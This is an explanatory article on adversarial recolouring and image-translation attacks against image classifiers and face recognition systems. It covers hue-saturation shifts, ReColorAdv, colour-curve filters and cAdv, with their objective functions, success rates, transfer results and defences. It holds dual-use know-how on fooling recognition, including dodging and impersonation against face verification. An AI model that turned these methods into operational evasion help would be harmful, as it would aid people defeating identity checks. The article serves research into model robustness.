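# Recolouring and image-translation attacks on face recognition and image classifiers

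## What these attacks are and how recognition systems can be fooled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err where a person would not. The best-known examples are photographs with added noise that is too faint to notice but changes the label the model returns. Recolouring and image-translation attacks instead make visible changes to things such as the colour of a wall or a person's hair, makeup or glasses. The attacker picks a version of the picture that looks ordinary but that the model gets wrong. These attacks target image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and face recognition systems, which match a face to an identity.

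### How a system gets from pixels to an answer

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that takes in these numbers and outputs one score per category. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual last steps. A function called softmax turns the raw scores, or logits, into positive numbers that add up to one, and the category with the largest number becomes the label. So an attacker with a picture of a cat only has to get the dog score slightly above the cat score, even if the picture looks nothing like a dog.

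Face recognition systems can't rely on a fixed list of categories, because most of the people they must handle were not in their training data. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a network to turn a cropped photograph of a face into 128 numbers, called an embedding. Each training example was a triplet of two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. The loss penalised the network unless the embeddings of the matching pair were closer together than those of the mismatched pair by a set margin. After training, photographs of one person have similar embeddings even when the lighting and angle differ, and the squared distance between two embeddings, from 0 (identical) to 4, measures how different the two faces are.

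Verification, which checks one face against one claimed identity, then comes down to a threshold d. If the distance is at most d, the system accepts the pair as the same person. In one set of difficult examples from Schroff and colleagues, a threshold of 1.1 sorted every pair correctly. On larger collections no threshold is perfect, and the choice of d fixes the false accept rate:

FAR(d) = (pairs of different people with distance ≤ d) / (all pairs of different people)

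Raising the threshold d lets more strangers through, while lowering it turns away more of the right people. Standards bodies usually decide what rate of false matches they can tolerate, then set the threshold to meet it. NIST, the US standards institute, tightened its required rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 when it revised its digital identity guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Identification, the search for a face among many, uses the same distances but looks for the nearest stored embeddings.

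Some experiments don't use the threshold. In *Adversarial Image Translation*, Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019) put a small classifier on top of the embedding, with one label per enrolled person. Such a system always returns someone on its list, so attacking it is different from attacking a system that can return "no match".

A false accept rate is an average over unselected pairs of different people. It doesn't limit how often an attacker can succeed by searching for an image whose score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

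### Noise attacks and the limit on pixel change

Developers train a network by computing how its error would change if they nudged each weight, then nudging the weights to reduce the error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead held the weights fixed, computed how the error would change with each pixel value, and moved every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increased the error.

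Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small steps suffice because their effects add up. When a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With ε at 0.007 and an illustrative average weight of 0.01, the score moves by more than 10, although no single input has changed visibly. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the researchers argued that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, the researchers changed the label that the GoogLeNet classifier gave to a photograph.

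A noise attack adds a perturbation to an image's pixels and keeps its size under a fixed limit. The size is usually measured with an Lp norm, which measures how much the altered image differs from the original, pixel by pixel. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of ε allows every pixel to change, but none by more than ε. The L0 norm counts how many pixels have changed.

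One reason for limiting the size of the change was to keep it invisible to people, as *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) recounts. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives a more practical reason. If a photograph is labelled "cat" and the change is small enough, the new picture is still a cat, so a computer can run the whole test without asking a person to check the label. Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had meant the limit as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that solutions to it would work more widely. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues wrote, the solutions did not seem to do so.

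The Lp limit is a poor measure of what people see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but, for most images, is a large change in any Lp norm. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a small Lp change can greatly alter what a person perceives. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the limit is a narrow match for real threats, but defend it as well defined, so a claim to resist such attacks can be shown to be false. A model that fails even this narrow test will also almost certainly fail broader ones.

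### Dropping the limit

In May 2018, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) proposed dropping the limit on how much an attack may change an image, in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people but that a person and the model label differently. Such an image need not be based on an original photograph, and theirs were entirely synthetic.

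Song and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits against a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof that no pixel change below a given size can alter the model's answer. The proof covered 94.2% of the test images for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They generated 1,000 images per digit, all made so that the model misclassified them, and paid five workers per image to identify the digit. For 88.8% of the images, the majority saw the digit the attackers had intended. The proof still holds, because it covers only small changes to existing images and the attack generated new ones.

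In September 2018, Brown, Carlini and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published a similar idea, which they had reached independently. Their paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which defenders would submit models that tell birds from bicycles and attackers could submit any picture. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture was unambiguously one of the two and the model confidently chose the other. Models could abstain, though not too often on ordinary pictures.

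Neither definition asks that the image look untouched. A bird with a bright line drawn across it would have counted in the contest, provided the judges still saw a bird. The later literature on recolouring and face editing generally wants more, and Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, wrote the fuller version down. An unrestricted attack starts from an image that the model gets right, changes it without an Lp limit on the pixels, and has to meet three conditions:

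- A person gives the altered image the same label as the original.
- The model gives it a different one.
- The altered image does not look modified (Fazlija and colleagues attach a numerical test to this).

For faces, "the same label" means the same individual, so someone who knows the person would still recognise them. The model must also have been right about the original picture, or an attacker could leave it unchanged and take credit for the model's own mistake. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this requirement, so an attack success rate, the share of attacked images that produce the wanted error, depends partly on which images the researchers counted.

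The third condition is also the one that real attackers need least consistently. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a strange border. But a person trying to walk past security guards must look like an ordinary visitor. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product where the altered input had to be *indistinguishable* from a particular original, and did not find a compelling example. Not looking modified is a weaker requirement, since the guards have no original to compare with.

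### Tools for making visible changes

Classifiers typically take in red, green and blue values, which make it awkward for an attacker to change a colour and keep everything else. Other colour systems separate colour from brightness. HSV describes a colour by its hue (a position on a colour wheel), saturation (how vivid or grey it is) and value (its brightness, taken as the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). CIELAB has one number for lightness, from 0 to 100, and two for colour, one running from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. The international lighting commission, the CIE, designed it so that equal distances between colours would look like roughly equal differences to people.

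An orange-brown pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50, out of 255, becomes green (50, 200, 100) if its hue is turned a third of the way round the colour wheel while its saturation and value stay fixed. The red value changes by 150, compared with about one for the noise in the GoogLeNet example. This change would exceed any ordinary Lp limit, yet if the pixel belongs to a painted wall, the result is simply a green wall. The two colours have the same brightness in HSV, but in CIELAB the lightness rises from about 54 to about 72, which is closer to what a viewer would report. An attack that keeps CIELAB lightness fixed therefore preserves a picture's light and shade more faithfully than one that keeps HSV value fixed. Colourisation, which predicts an image's colours from its lightness alone, also relies on separating lightness from colour.

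Changing a hairstyle or adding glasses requires more than altering colour values, so these attacks use generative models. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that compete during training. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, which pushes the generator towards realistic images. "Adversarial" refers to this competition, not to adversarial examples. In image translation, the generator takes as input an existing photograph and a desired property, such as blond hair instead of black. StarGAN, which Kakizaki and Yoshida built on, handles many properties with one generator.

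A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, often guided by a text description. To edit a photograph, it can start from a partly noised copy, so that the general layout stays the same while details change.

To use one of these models in an attack, the attacker adds a second goal. Song and colleagues, for instance, searched their generator's inputs for one that scored well on a sum of separate terms. One term rewarded the wrong answer from the target model. Another rewarded the right answer from a second classifier, which stood in for the human viewer, and a third kept the search near a random starting point so that the results would vary. Most attacks on faces have a similar tension in their objective, with one part favouring the model's error and the rest keeping the picture acceptable to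 a person.

### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can directly compute which changes to an image will make it fail. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence test it against white-box attacks, since a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less. But an attack's high white-box success against a model that anyone can download is weak evidence that it would work on a commercial system whose weights are secret.

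The two settings are connected because an adversarial example made on one model often fools another, a property called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that models with different designs or different training data frequently misclassify the same example. An attacker can therefore train or download a substitute model, attack it, and try the result on the real target.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer and is usually harder. In face recognition, the corresponding goals are called dodging, which is failing to be recognised as oneself, and impersonation, which is being recognised as a chosen other person. A dodger has to push the distance between his embedding and that of his own photograph above the threshold, while an impersonator has to bring the distance to someone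 else's below it. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, so a success rate for either is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the threshold.

### An edited file or a changed face

Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers studying adversarial examples commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker edits the pixels directly. The system then receives exactly the file the attacker changed. This is realistic for a photograph that someone uploads to a website or posts where a face search engine will collect it. It is much less realistic for a gate with a camera, where the attacker has to change his actual face and the change has to work despite the lighting, the angle and the lens.

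A colour shift across a whole photograph exists only in the image file. Changes to hair colour, makeup and glasses can also be made physically, which is one reason they interest researchers. Kakizaki and Yoshida ruled out rotated images because nobody can present one at passport control, and chose hair colour, makeup and eyeglasses instead. But they tested digital images, and real hair dye cannot reproduce the exact pixel values in a network's rendering of blond hair.

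Security practice treats the two routes separately. NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* explains that presentation attack detection checks whether a live face is in front of the camera, rather than a photo, a replay or a mask. Injection attack detection looks for forged media fed into the data stream behind the camera. If a system requires a live capture, an attacker with even a perfect edited image needs to inject it. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Revision 4 of NIST's digital identity guidelines introduced requirements for detecting injection attacks.

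Gilmer and colleagues consider an intruder who has to pass as a specific authorised person at a checkpoint with a human guard beside the camera. They think he would do better with a good prosthetic mask, which might fool both the guard and the software, than with adversarial glasses, which fool only the software.

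## Shifting all colours by one rule: the hue-saturation shift and ReColorAdv

The simplest way to recolour a photograph is to turn every colour in it by the same amount round the colour wheel. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack. They add one random number to the hue of every pixel and another to its saturation, leave the HSV value alone, and run the classifier on the result. If the label has not changed, they draw two new numbers and try again, up to 1,000 times. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, only the label it returns for each picture. (Some later papers call this hue-saturation shift SemanticAdv, which is also the name of an unrelated attack on faces.)

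With hue, saturation and value all on a scale from 0 to 1, trial i out of N replaces each pixel (h, s, v) with:

h′ = (h + δ_H) mod 1
s′ = s + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1
v′ = v

The attack draws the hue shift δ_H uniformly from the whole colour wheel. On trial i, it draws the saturation shift δ_S from the range −i/N to i/N. Since i starts at 0, the first trial changes only the hue, and later trials may also make the picture greyer or more vivid. Hosseini and Poovendran widened the range gradually because large saturation shifts look unnatural. They shifted every pixel's colour by the same amount because separate random shifts would have left visible noise.

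A red pixel with the RGB values (200, 40, 40) becomes green, (40, 200, 40), when its hue moves by a third of the wheel. Two channels change by 160 each, whereas a common limit for noise attacks is 8. The HSV value, which is the largest of the three numbers, stays at 200. If the same trial also lowers the saturation by 0.1, the pixel becomes a slightly paler green, (60, 200, 60). As with the earlier orange-brown pixel that turned green, the CIELAB lightness still rises, here from about 44 to about 71.

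### The argument from shape

Hosseini and Poovendran chose colour because of shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name new objects mainly by their shape and give less weight to properties such as size or texture. Convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, also work on the spatial layout of a picture, and an earlier study had found a shape bias in them too. Both people and networks should therefore still recognise a blue frog as a frog. A model that gets it wrong must be relying on colour more than a person would.

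The premise about networks has not held up well. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, cite later work by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, rely on texture. The premise about people also has exceptions, since people tell lemons from limes largely by colour. But Hosseini and Poovendran ran their test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs whose ten categories, such as ship, cat and truck, do not depend on colour in this way.

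VGG16, a standard convolutional network, labelled 93.6% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 5.7% under the attack. The attack tried up to 1,000 recolourings of each image, and a single wrong label counted as a failure. One random hue shift changed the label for only a little over 14% of the images, so VGG16 could still recognise most objects after a single recolouring. The images that withstood the most attempts also received the widest range of saturation shifts, so they may have ended up looking the least natural. Hosseini and Poovendran claimed that the objects stay recognisable, but they supported this with sample images and did not test it on a panel of viewers.

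With only two numbers to vary, the attacker has little control over which wrong label the classifier gives. When Hosseini and Poovendran aimed for particular wrong labels on CIFAR-10, they succeeded 35.4% of the time, or for about three of the nine wrong labels on an average picture. Bhattad and colleagues succeeded only 1.20% of the time on ImageNet.

The shift also worked against a model that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained, meaning that they trained it on images altered by noise attacks, with the correct labels. The model classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly but only 8.4% of colour-shifted ones, hardly better than the undefended network. Training VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted images helped far more. Its accuracy under attack was 69.1%, though its accuracy on ordinary images fell by a few points to 89.9%. Hosseini and Poovendran cautioned that a network trained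 this way has not necessarily learned to recognise objects by shape, and would probably fail on some other kind of change.

### ReColorAdv: one function for every colour

A threat model is a statement of which changes an attacker may make. In a noise attack, each pixel x_i becomes x_i + δ_i, with its own small δ_i. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a functional threat model, in which every pixel instead passes through the same function f:

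(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Pixels that had the same colour before the change still match afterwards. This tends to preserve the outlines and shading of objects, so Laidlaw and Feizi argued that an attacker can make larger changes this way than with noise before anyone notices. The hue-saturation shift is a special case, with f(h, s, v) = (h + δ_H, s + δ_S, v).

ReColorAdv recolours images with a much more flexible function than the hue-saturation shift. The function assigns a new colour to each point on a grid of colours, and interpolates between the eight surrounding grid points for any colour in between. In RGB the grid has 25 points along each channel, or 15,625 in total, and each has three adjustable numbers. The hue-saturation shift has only two adjustable numbers in total. Random trial and error would not work with so many numbers, so ReColorAdv needs the model's weights. At each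 step, it computes how changing each number would affect the model's scores and adjusts all the numbers slightly. The main experiments use 300 steps.

The attack minimises

L_adv(f, x) + λ · L_smooth(f)

while no colour may move by more than a set amount ε along any of the three colour coordinates. The first term measures how far the model still is from a mistake. If x′ is the recoloured image, g(x′)_i the model's score for label i, and y the correct label, then

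L_adv = max( g(x′)_y − max_{i≠y} g(x′)_i , 0 )

which falls to zero once some wrong label has caught up with the right one. (The formula printed in the paper has the two scores the other way round, which is the version for an attack that aims at a chosen label y.) The second term keeps the function smooth:

L_smooth = Σ ‖(f(a) − a) − (f(b) − b)‖, summed over neighbouring grid colours a and b

Here f(a) − a is the direction and distance that colour a moves. The penalty is small if similar colours move in similar ways, for example if yellowish greens get lighter when greens do. Laidlaw and Feizi enforced the limit ε by cutting off any excess. Smoothness was harder to impose as a strict rule, so they made it a penalty with a weight λ of 0.05.

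In RGB, ReColorAdv used an ε of 0.1, or about 25 on the 255-point scale. The red pixel from earlier could become (175, 65, 40), a browner red, but never green. ReColorAdv is therefore a milder attack than the hue-saturation shift, and its limit on each pixel means it isn't fully unrestricted. It was designed to make changes that people would not notice at all.

Equal steps in RGB don't look equally large to people, and the RGB attack left bright green patches in one of the sample images. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore preferred CIELUV, which, like the related CIELAB, is designed to make equal steps look equally large. Its coordinates are L for lightness and U and V for colour. The CIELUV version looked more natural and was also stronger, leaving an ordinary classifier with 3.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.9% for the RGB version. They used a coarser grid for lightness than for colour,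 after finding that a fine one could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. They say they limited changes to 6 units for L and 3 for U and V, because people notice changes of colour more easily. This conflicts with the scaling they give, by which the same setting of 0.06 allows U and V to move by 12.

### ReColorAdv combined with other attacks

A colour function and a noise attack can each produce images that the other cannot, as Laidlaw and Feizi proved for a simple case. For example, suppose two grey pixels both have the value 200, noise may change each pixel by at most 8, and the function may darken the whole image by up to 10%. Darkening brings both pixels to 180, and noise can then lift one of them to 188. Neither attack could do this alone, because noise cannot move either pixel that far and darkening keeps equal pixels equal.

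They tested the combinations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, another convolutional network, and added a third attack, StAdv, which slides pixels a short distance sideways. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent. TRADES is a training method other researchers designed to resist noise.

| How the model was trained | No attack | ReColorAdv | Noise | ReColorAdv + noise | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
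| Ordinary images only | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| On noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| On all three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

ReColorAdv adds nothing against an undefended model, since noise alone already reduces its accuracy to zero. It does make a difference against defended models. The TRADES model classified 53.6% of images correctly under noise alone, but only 22.0% when the images were also recoloured. Training on all three attacks at once helped surprisingly little. One likely reason is that the combined attacks need many steps to reach full strength, and limits on computation kept Laidlaw and Feizi to 100 steps per image during training, compared with 300 in the test.

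The model trained on noise also resisted ReColorAdv slightly better than the model trained on ReColorAdv, with 50.6% accuracy against 45.8%. The hue-saturation shift, however, left a noise-trained model with only 8.4%. The size of the colour change probably explains most of the difference. Noise training teaches a model to tolerate small changes to every pixel, and ReColorAdv's changes are fairly small, while the hue-saturation shift can turn red into green.

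Converting every picture to grey before classifying it fails as a defence against an attacker who knows about it, because ReColorAdv can change lightness as well as colour. An ordinary model that worked on grey images had 4.1% accuracy under attack, about the same as the colour model, and was less accurate than the colour model on untouched photographs (88.3%).

### Adversarial Color Enhancement: a photographer's colour curve

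Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, replaced the colour grid with something that photographers already use, the colour curve in editing software. The curve takes a channel's value x, from 0 to 1, and returns a new value. It consists of K straight pieces of equal width, and a number θ_k sets how far piece k rises. For a value in piece k,

F(x) = θ₁ + … + θ_{k−1} + (K·x − (k − 1)) · θ_k

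where no θ is negative and they all add up to 1. When every θ equals 1/K, the curve is a straight diagonal and the picture stays as it was. With four pieces and θ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), a value of 0.6 falls in the third piece and becomes 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, which is darker. Since the curve always runs from 0 to 1 without falling, pure black and pure white keep their places.

The attack minimises a misclassification loss like ReColorAdv's, plus a penalty, λ · Σ(θ_k − 1/K)², for a curve's deviation from the diagonal. With 64 pieces and λ at 5, it fooled Inception-V3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, on 93.2% of 1,000 test images when the attacker had the model's weights. On the same images, Zhao and colleagues measured a 79.3% success rate for ReColorAdv, and 89.2% after loosening its limit to 51 out of 255. With λ at zero, their own attack succeeded more often but could produce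 unrealistic colours.

They also tried picking the curve at random, as Hosseini and Poovendran had done with hue and saturation. Random search did worse than following the gradient, even with many more attempts, and it got worse as the curve gained pieces, while the gradient version improved. Random search suits an attack that has to choose two numbers but works poorly when there are dozens.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), replaced the penalty on the curve with fixed bounds and tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The filter attack cut an undefended model's accuracy from 95.6% to 7.1%. A model trained on filtered images kept 54.0%, but one trained on noise kept only 16.5%. Under a noise attack, the filter-trained model did no better than the undefended one (5.5% against 7.8%), so neither kind of training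 gave much protection against the other attack. The 16.5% is between the accuracies that noise-trained models kept under the hue-saturation shift (8.4%) and ReColorAdv (50.6%). The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it fits the idea that noise training helps only when the colour change is small.

### Skin, sky and the limits of a global rule

All three attacks choose a pixel's new colour based only on its old colour. If a blue shirt and a patch of blue sky have the same RGB values, they get the same new values, although a viewer would accept a shirt in any colour. The hue-saturation shift is the most limited, because it applies the same shift to every colour. Rotating the hue by a third of a full turn makes a red wall green, but it also changes a skin tone of (224, 172, 140) to (140, 224, 172), a mint green. Laidlaw and Feizi criticised earlier recolouring attacks, including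 this one, for producing green skies and purple grass.

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) lists four kinds of region where strange colours catch the eye: people, sky, vegetation and water. Walls and curtains can be almost any colour. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that the hue-saturation shift fooled unseen classifiers more often than their own attack did. They attribute this to the large changes the shift makes across the whole image, which also make the image look wrong.

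They measured the damage with NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph, and got mixed results. On ImageNet, the shifted images that fooled one classifier averaged 4.80, against 5.23 for the originals. On CIFAR-10 and a set of scene photographs, the shifted images scored slightly higher than the originals. Odd colours may matter less in CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, but this can't explain the result for the scene photographs. A general score for photographic quality may also be insensitive to unnatural colours, such as purple grass.

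ReColorAdv avoids the problem mostly by keeping its changes small. Its function could in principle leave skin tones unchanged while altering all other colours, but the objective doesn't reward this, and wood or sand of the same shade would also have to stay unchanged. Zhao and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two attacked versions of a picture they would rather share on social media. The workers chose ReColorAdv over the filter attack 67.1% of the time. They also tended to prefer cAdv, a more localised recolouring attack, to the filter attack when the filter had given something in the picture an unnatural colour.

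But treating regions differently doesn't always produce a better picture. The same workers preferred the global filter to ColorFool, which protects skin and sky, in 60.1% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues inspected the images and found that ColorFool often gave unrealistic colours to the things it didn't protect.

Zhao and colleagues had already tried to fix their filter in the original paper by giving each object in an image its own curve and its own penalty. They separated the objects with a segmentation model, a second network that marks which pixels belong to which object. On a photograph of a cat on a blanket, they tested a strict penalty for the cat with a loose one for the blanket, and also the reverse. Both versions fooled the classifier, but the one that recoloured the blanket looked more realistic because blankets come in many more colours than cats do.

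## Recolouring with a colourisation network: cAdv

Bhattad and colleagues' attack, cAdv, first appeared in 2019. They used a neural network trained to colour black-and-white photographs to find out which things in a picture could plausibly have another colour. The attack discards a photograph's colours, keeps the lightness, and has the network fill in new colours that make a classifier give a wrong answer. A pixel's new colour depends partly on its surroundings, so two patches that were originally the same blue can end up different colours, which none of the global rules allows.

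### Colouring from a few hints

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, built the network for people who want to colour old photographs. It takes three inputs:

- the CIELAB lightness of every pixel
- a few hints, which are colours that the user has placed at particular points
- a mask that marks where those points are

The network needs the mask because grey is zero on both of CIELAB's colour scales, so without a mask a request for grey would be identical to no request. The network outputs two colour values for every pixel, which combine with the lightness to give a full-colour picture.

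Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs with the colours removed. They revealed the true colour of a few small patches chosen at random and trained the network to restore the rest. It learned to spread a hint across the surrounding area, so a few clicks can change the colours of a whole picture. It also learned which colours are usual for common things such as plants, but Zhang and colleagues note that it can produce unlikely ones if the user wants them.

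### What the attacker changes

Someone restoring a photograph picks hints that give pleasing colours, while cAdv picks hints that make a classifier fail. Let L be the picture's lightness, H the hints, M the mask, C the colourisation network with its weights θ, F the classifier and t the wrong label the attacker wants. The attack looks for

(H\*, M\*) = argmin over H and M of J( F( C(L, H, M; θ) ), t )

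J is the cross-entropy loss, here −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to label t. The loss is 4.6 when p is 1% and 0.1 when p is 90%. At each step, the attacker backpropagates through both networks to compute how changes to the hints and the mask would affect the loss, then adjusts them to reduce it. This requires the weights of both networks. Zhang and colleagues published the colourisation network's weights, so in practice the difficulty is obtaining the classifier's.

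Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the colourisation network's weights θ instead of its inputs. This fooled the classifier too, but the colours looked wrong, probably because the weights hold everything the network has learned about natural colours and J does not penalise losing that knowledge. When the weights stay fixed, every candidate picture comes from a network that still fits colours to objects.

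### Where colours may change

Fixed weights aren't enough to keep a picture realistic, because the network will follow a strange hint. Bhattad and colleagues therefore added a way to find the parts of a picture whose colour is hard to predict. It relies on a second output of the colourisation network. For each pixel, the network gives a probability for each of 313 possible colours, which Zhang and colleagues had used to suggest a palette to the user. The entropy of these probabilities,

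E = − Σ p_q · ln p_q, summed over the 313 colours q

measures how uncertain the colour is. Suppose the network gives a patch of road a 90% chance of being one shade of grey and a 10% chance of being another. Its entropy is about 0.33. An umbrella that could equally well be any of four colours has an entropy of about 1.39. A viewer would probably accept a change to the umbrella but not to the road.

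The attack sorts the pixels into eight clusters by their original colours and averages the entropy within each cluster. It then takes its starting hints from the original colours of the clusters with the lowest entropy. These hints keep the road close to its real grey but let the umbrella change colour. The variants of cAdv differ in how many clusters supply hints. Hints from one cluster let most of the picture change freely, while hints from many clusters keep it close to the original. Bhattad and colleagues found that 50 hints from four clusters gave the best compromise between realistic colours and a strong attack.

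The protection has two weaknesses. The attack starts from the original colours but then adjusts the hints and the mask, so a road can still change colour if that helps to fool the classifier. The clusters also group pixels by colour rather than by object, so a blue shirt and the sky behind it may share one average entropy.

### Success on ImageNet

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv against three standard convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG19) on images from ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With access to the target's weights, cAdv produced the attacker's chosen wrong label more than 99% of the time, compared with 1.20% for the hue-saturation shift. Because the test covered only ten classes, it doesn't establish that every label is equally easy to reach.

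Recoloured images made to fool ResNet50 also fooled the other two networks 28.56% and 31.00% of the time. Images from an iterative noise attack, which adds noise in many small steps, did so 17.33% and 12.95% of the time. Recolouring therefore transferred better than noise, though most recoloured images still failed to fool the other networks.

*Natural Color Fool* (2022), which introduced a later recolouring attack, independently tested cAdv on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. Images made on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, fooled VGG-19 40.8% of the time and ResNet-50 41.2% of the time. Those made on Inception-V3 fooled them only 23.4% and 20.8% of the time, so the choice of substitute model changed the success rate by almost a factor of two. The test counted any wrong label as a success, so these rates include the models' ordinary mistakes. VGG-19 mislabelled 11.4% of the untouched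 images and ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.5%.

The crude hue-saturation shift did better than cAdv on all eight other models when the images were made using Inception-V3, but cAdv did better on most of the other models when the source was ResNet-18. Choosing colours carefully therefore does not always help when the attacker can't see the target's weights and will accept any wrong label. By 2025, newer methods had overtaken both attacks. *TRAIL* (2025) compared its own diffusion-based attack with seven earlier unrestricted attacks, including cAdv, and found that its own transferred best.

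### Colours as clues

cAdv leaves the lightness of a picture unchanged, so the outlines and shading remain and any change in the label must come from the colours. In one example from Bhattad and colleagues, the attack turned a road blue and the classifier labelled the picture a tench, a freshwater fish. Blue is a common colour for water, and the classifier may have learned to associate it with fish.

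Bhattad and colleagues found other cases in which the attack used colours associated with the target class. Because of this colour affinity, it is easier to move a picture towards a class whose usual colours would look natural in it. If reaching the target class means turning a road blue, the attacker has to choose between a weaker attack and an odd-looking road.

The affinity may also help to explain why cAdv transfers better than noise. Networks trained on the same photographs could learn similar links between colours and labels, whereas noise can exploit quirks of one network. But the colourisation network learned which colours are plausible from ImageNet, which was also the classifiers' training set, so the attack might work less well on pictures unlike those in that collection.

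### Captions and textures

The same method works on models that caption images. Bhattad and colleagues replaced the classifier in the objective with a captioning model and tested the attack on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. They targeted a single word of the caption, for example to make the model write "dog" for a picture of something else. The colourisation step did not need to change, because the attack only requires a loss that it can backpropagate to the hints.

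Their second attack, tAdv, changes texture. It adds some of the texture of a photograph from the target class to the victim's picture, while a second term in the objective pushes the classifier towards the wrong label. tAdv measures texture by the correlations between a network's responses to different visual patterns, as do programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting. Unlike cAdv, it can alter lightness, and it has no separate network to guide it towards natural-looking changes.

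### Which picture looks real?

Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 crowdsourcing workers pairs of pictures, one original and one attacked, for a few seconds at a time and asked them to pick the more realistic one. The workers chose the cAdv picture in an average of 47.6% of cases, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart.

If workers recognised the fake with certainty in some pairs and guessed in all the others, this number would mean that they recognised it in only about 5% of pairs. But a recoloured picture can also win because its colours are more attractive, and such wins would offset pairs in which the fake was obvious. An average close to 50% is therefore compatible with a fair number of pictures that look wrong. The workers were also judging realism, not whether someone had changed the colours, and later studies put that question to people more directly.

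*Natural Color Fool* scored the images with NIMA, the photograph-rating network. cAdv's images scored lowest among six recolouring attacks on technical quality, at 4.72, against 4.89 for ReColorAdv and 5.03 for the originals. Because NIMA's scores for the hue-saturation shift were inconsistent, this is weak evidence that cAdv's images look worse, but it does not support the idea that they are indistinguishable from real ones.

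### JPEG compression and feature squeezing

Some defences leave the classifier as it is and clean up the picture first. The simplest is to save the picture as a JPEG. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, describe the steps:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Store the colour channels at a lower resolution, because people are less sensitive to fine colour detail.
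3. Divide each channel into small square blocks and rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes to rapid ones.
4. Round off the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the rapid ones.

The last step removes much of the faint, rapidly varying noise that noise attacks add. Das and colleagues found that even very light compression sharply reduced the success of one such attack, DeepFool, on CIFAR-10. But if an attack turns a whole wall from orange to green, the change within each block is nearly uniform, so it mostly alters the slowest pattern, the block's average colour, which JPEG preserves well.

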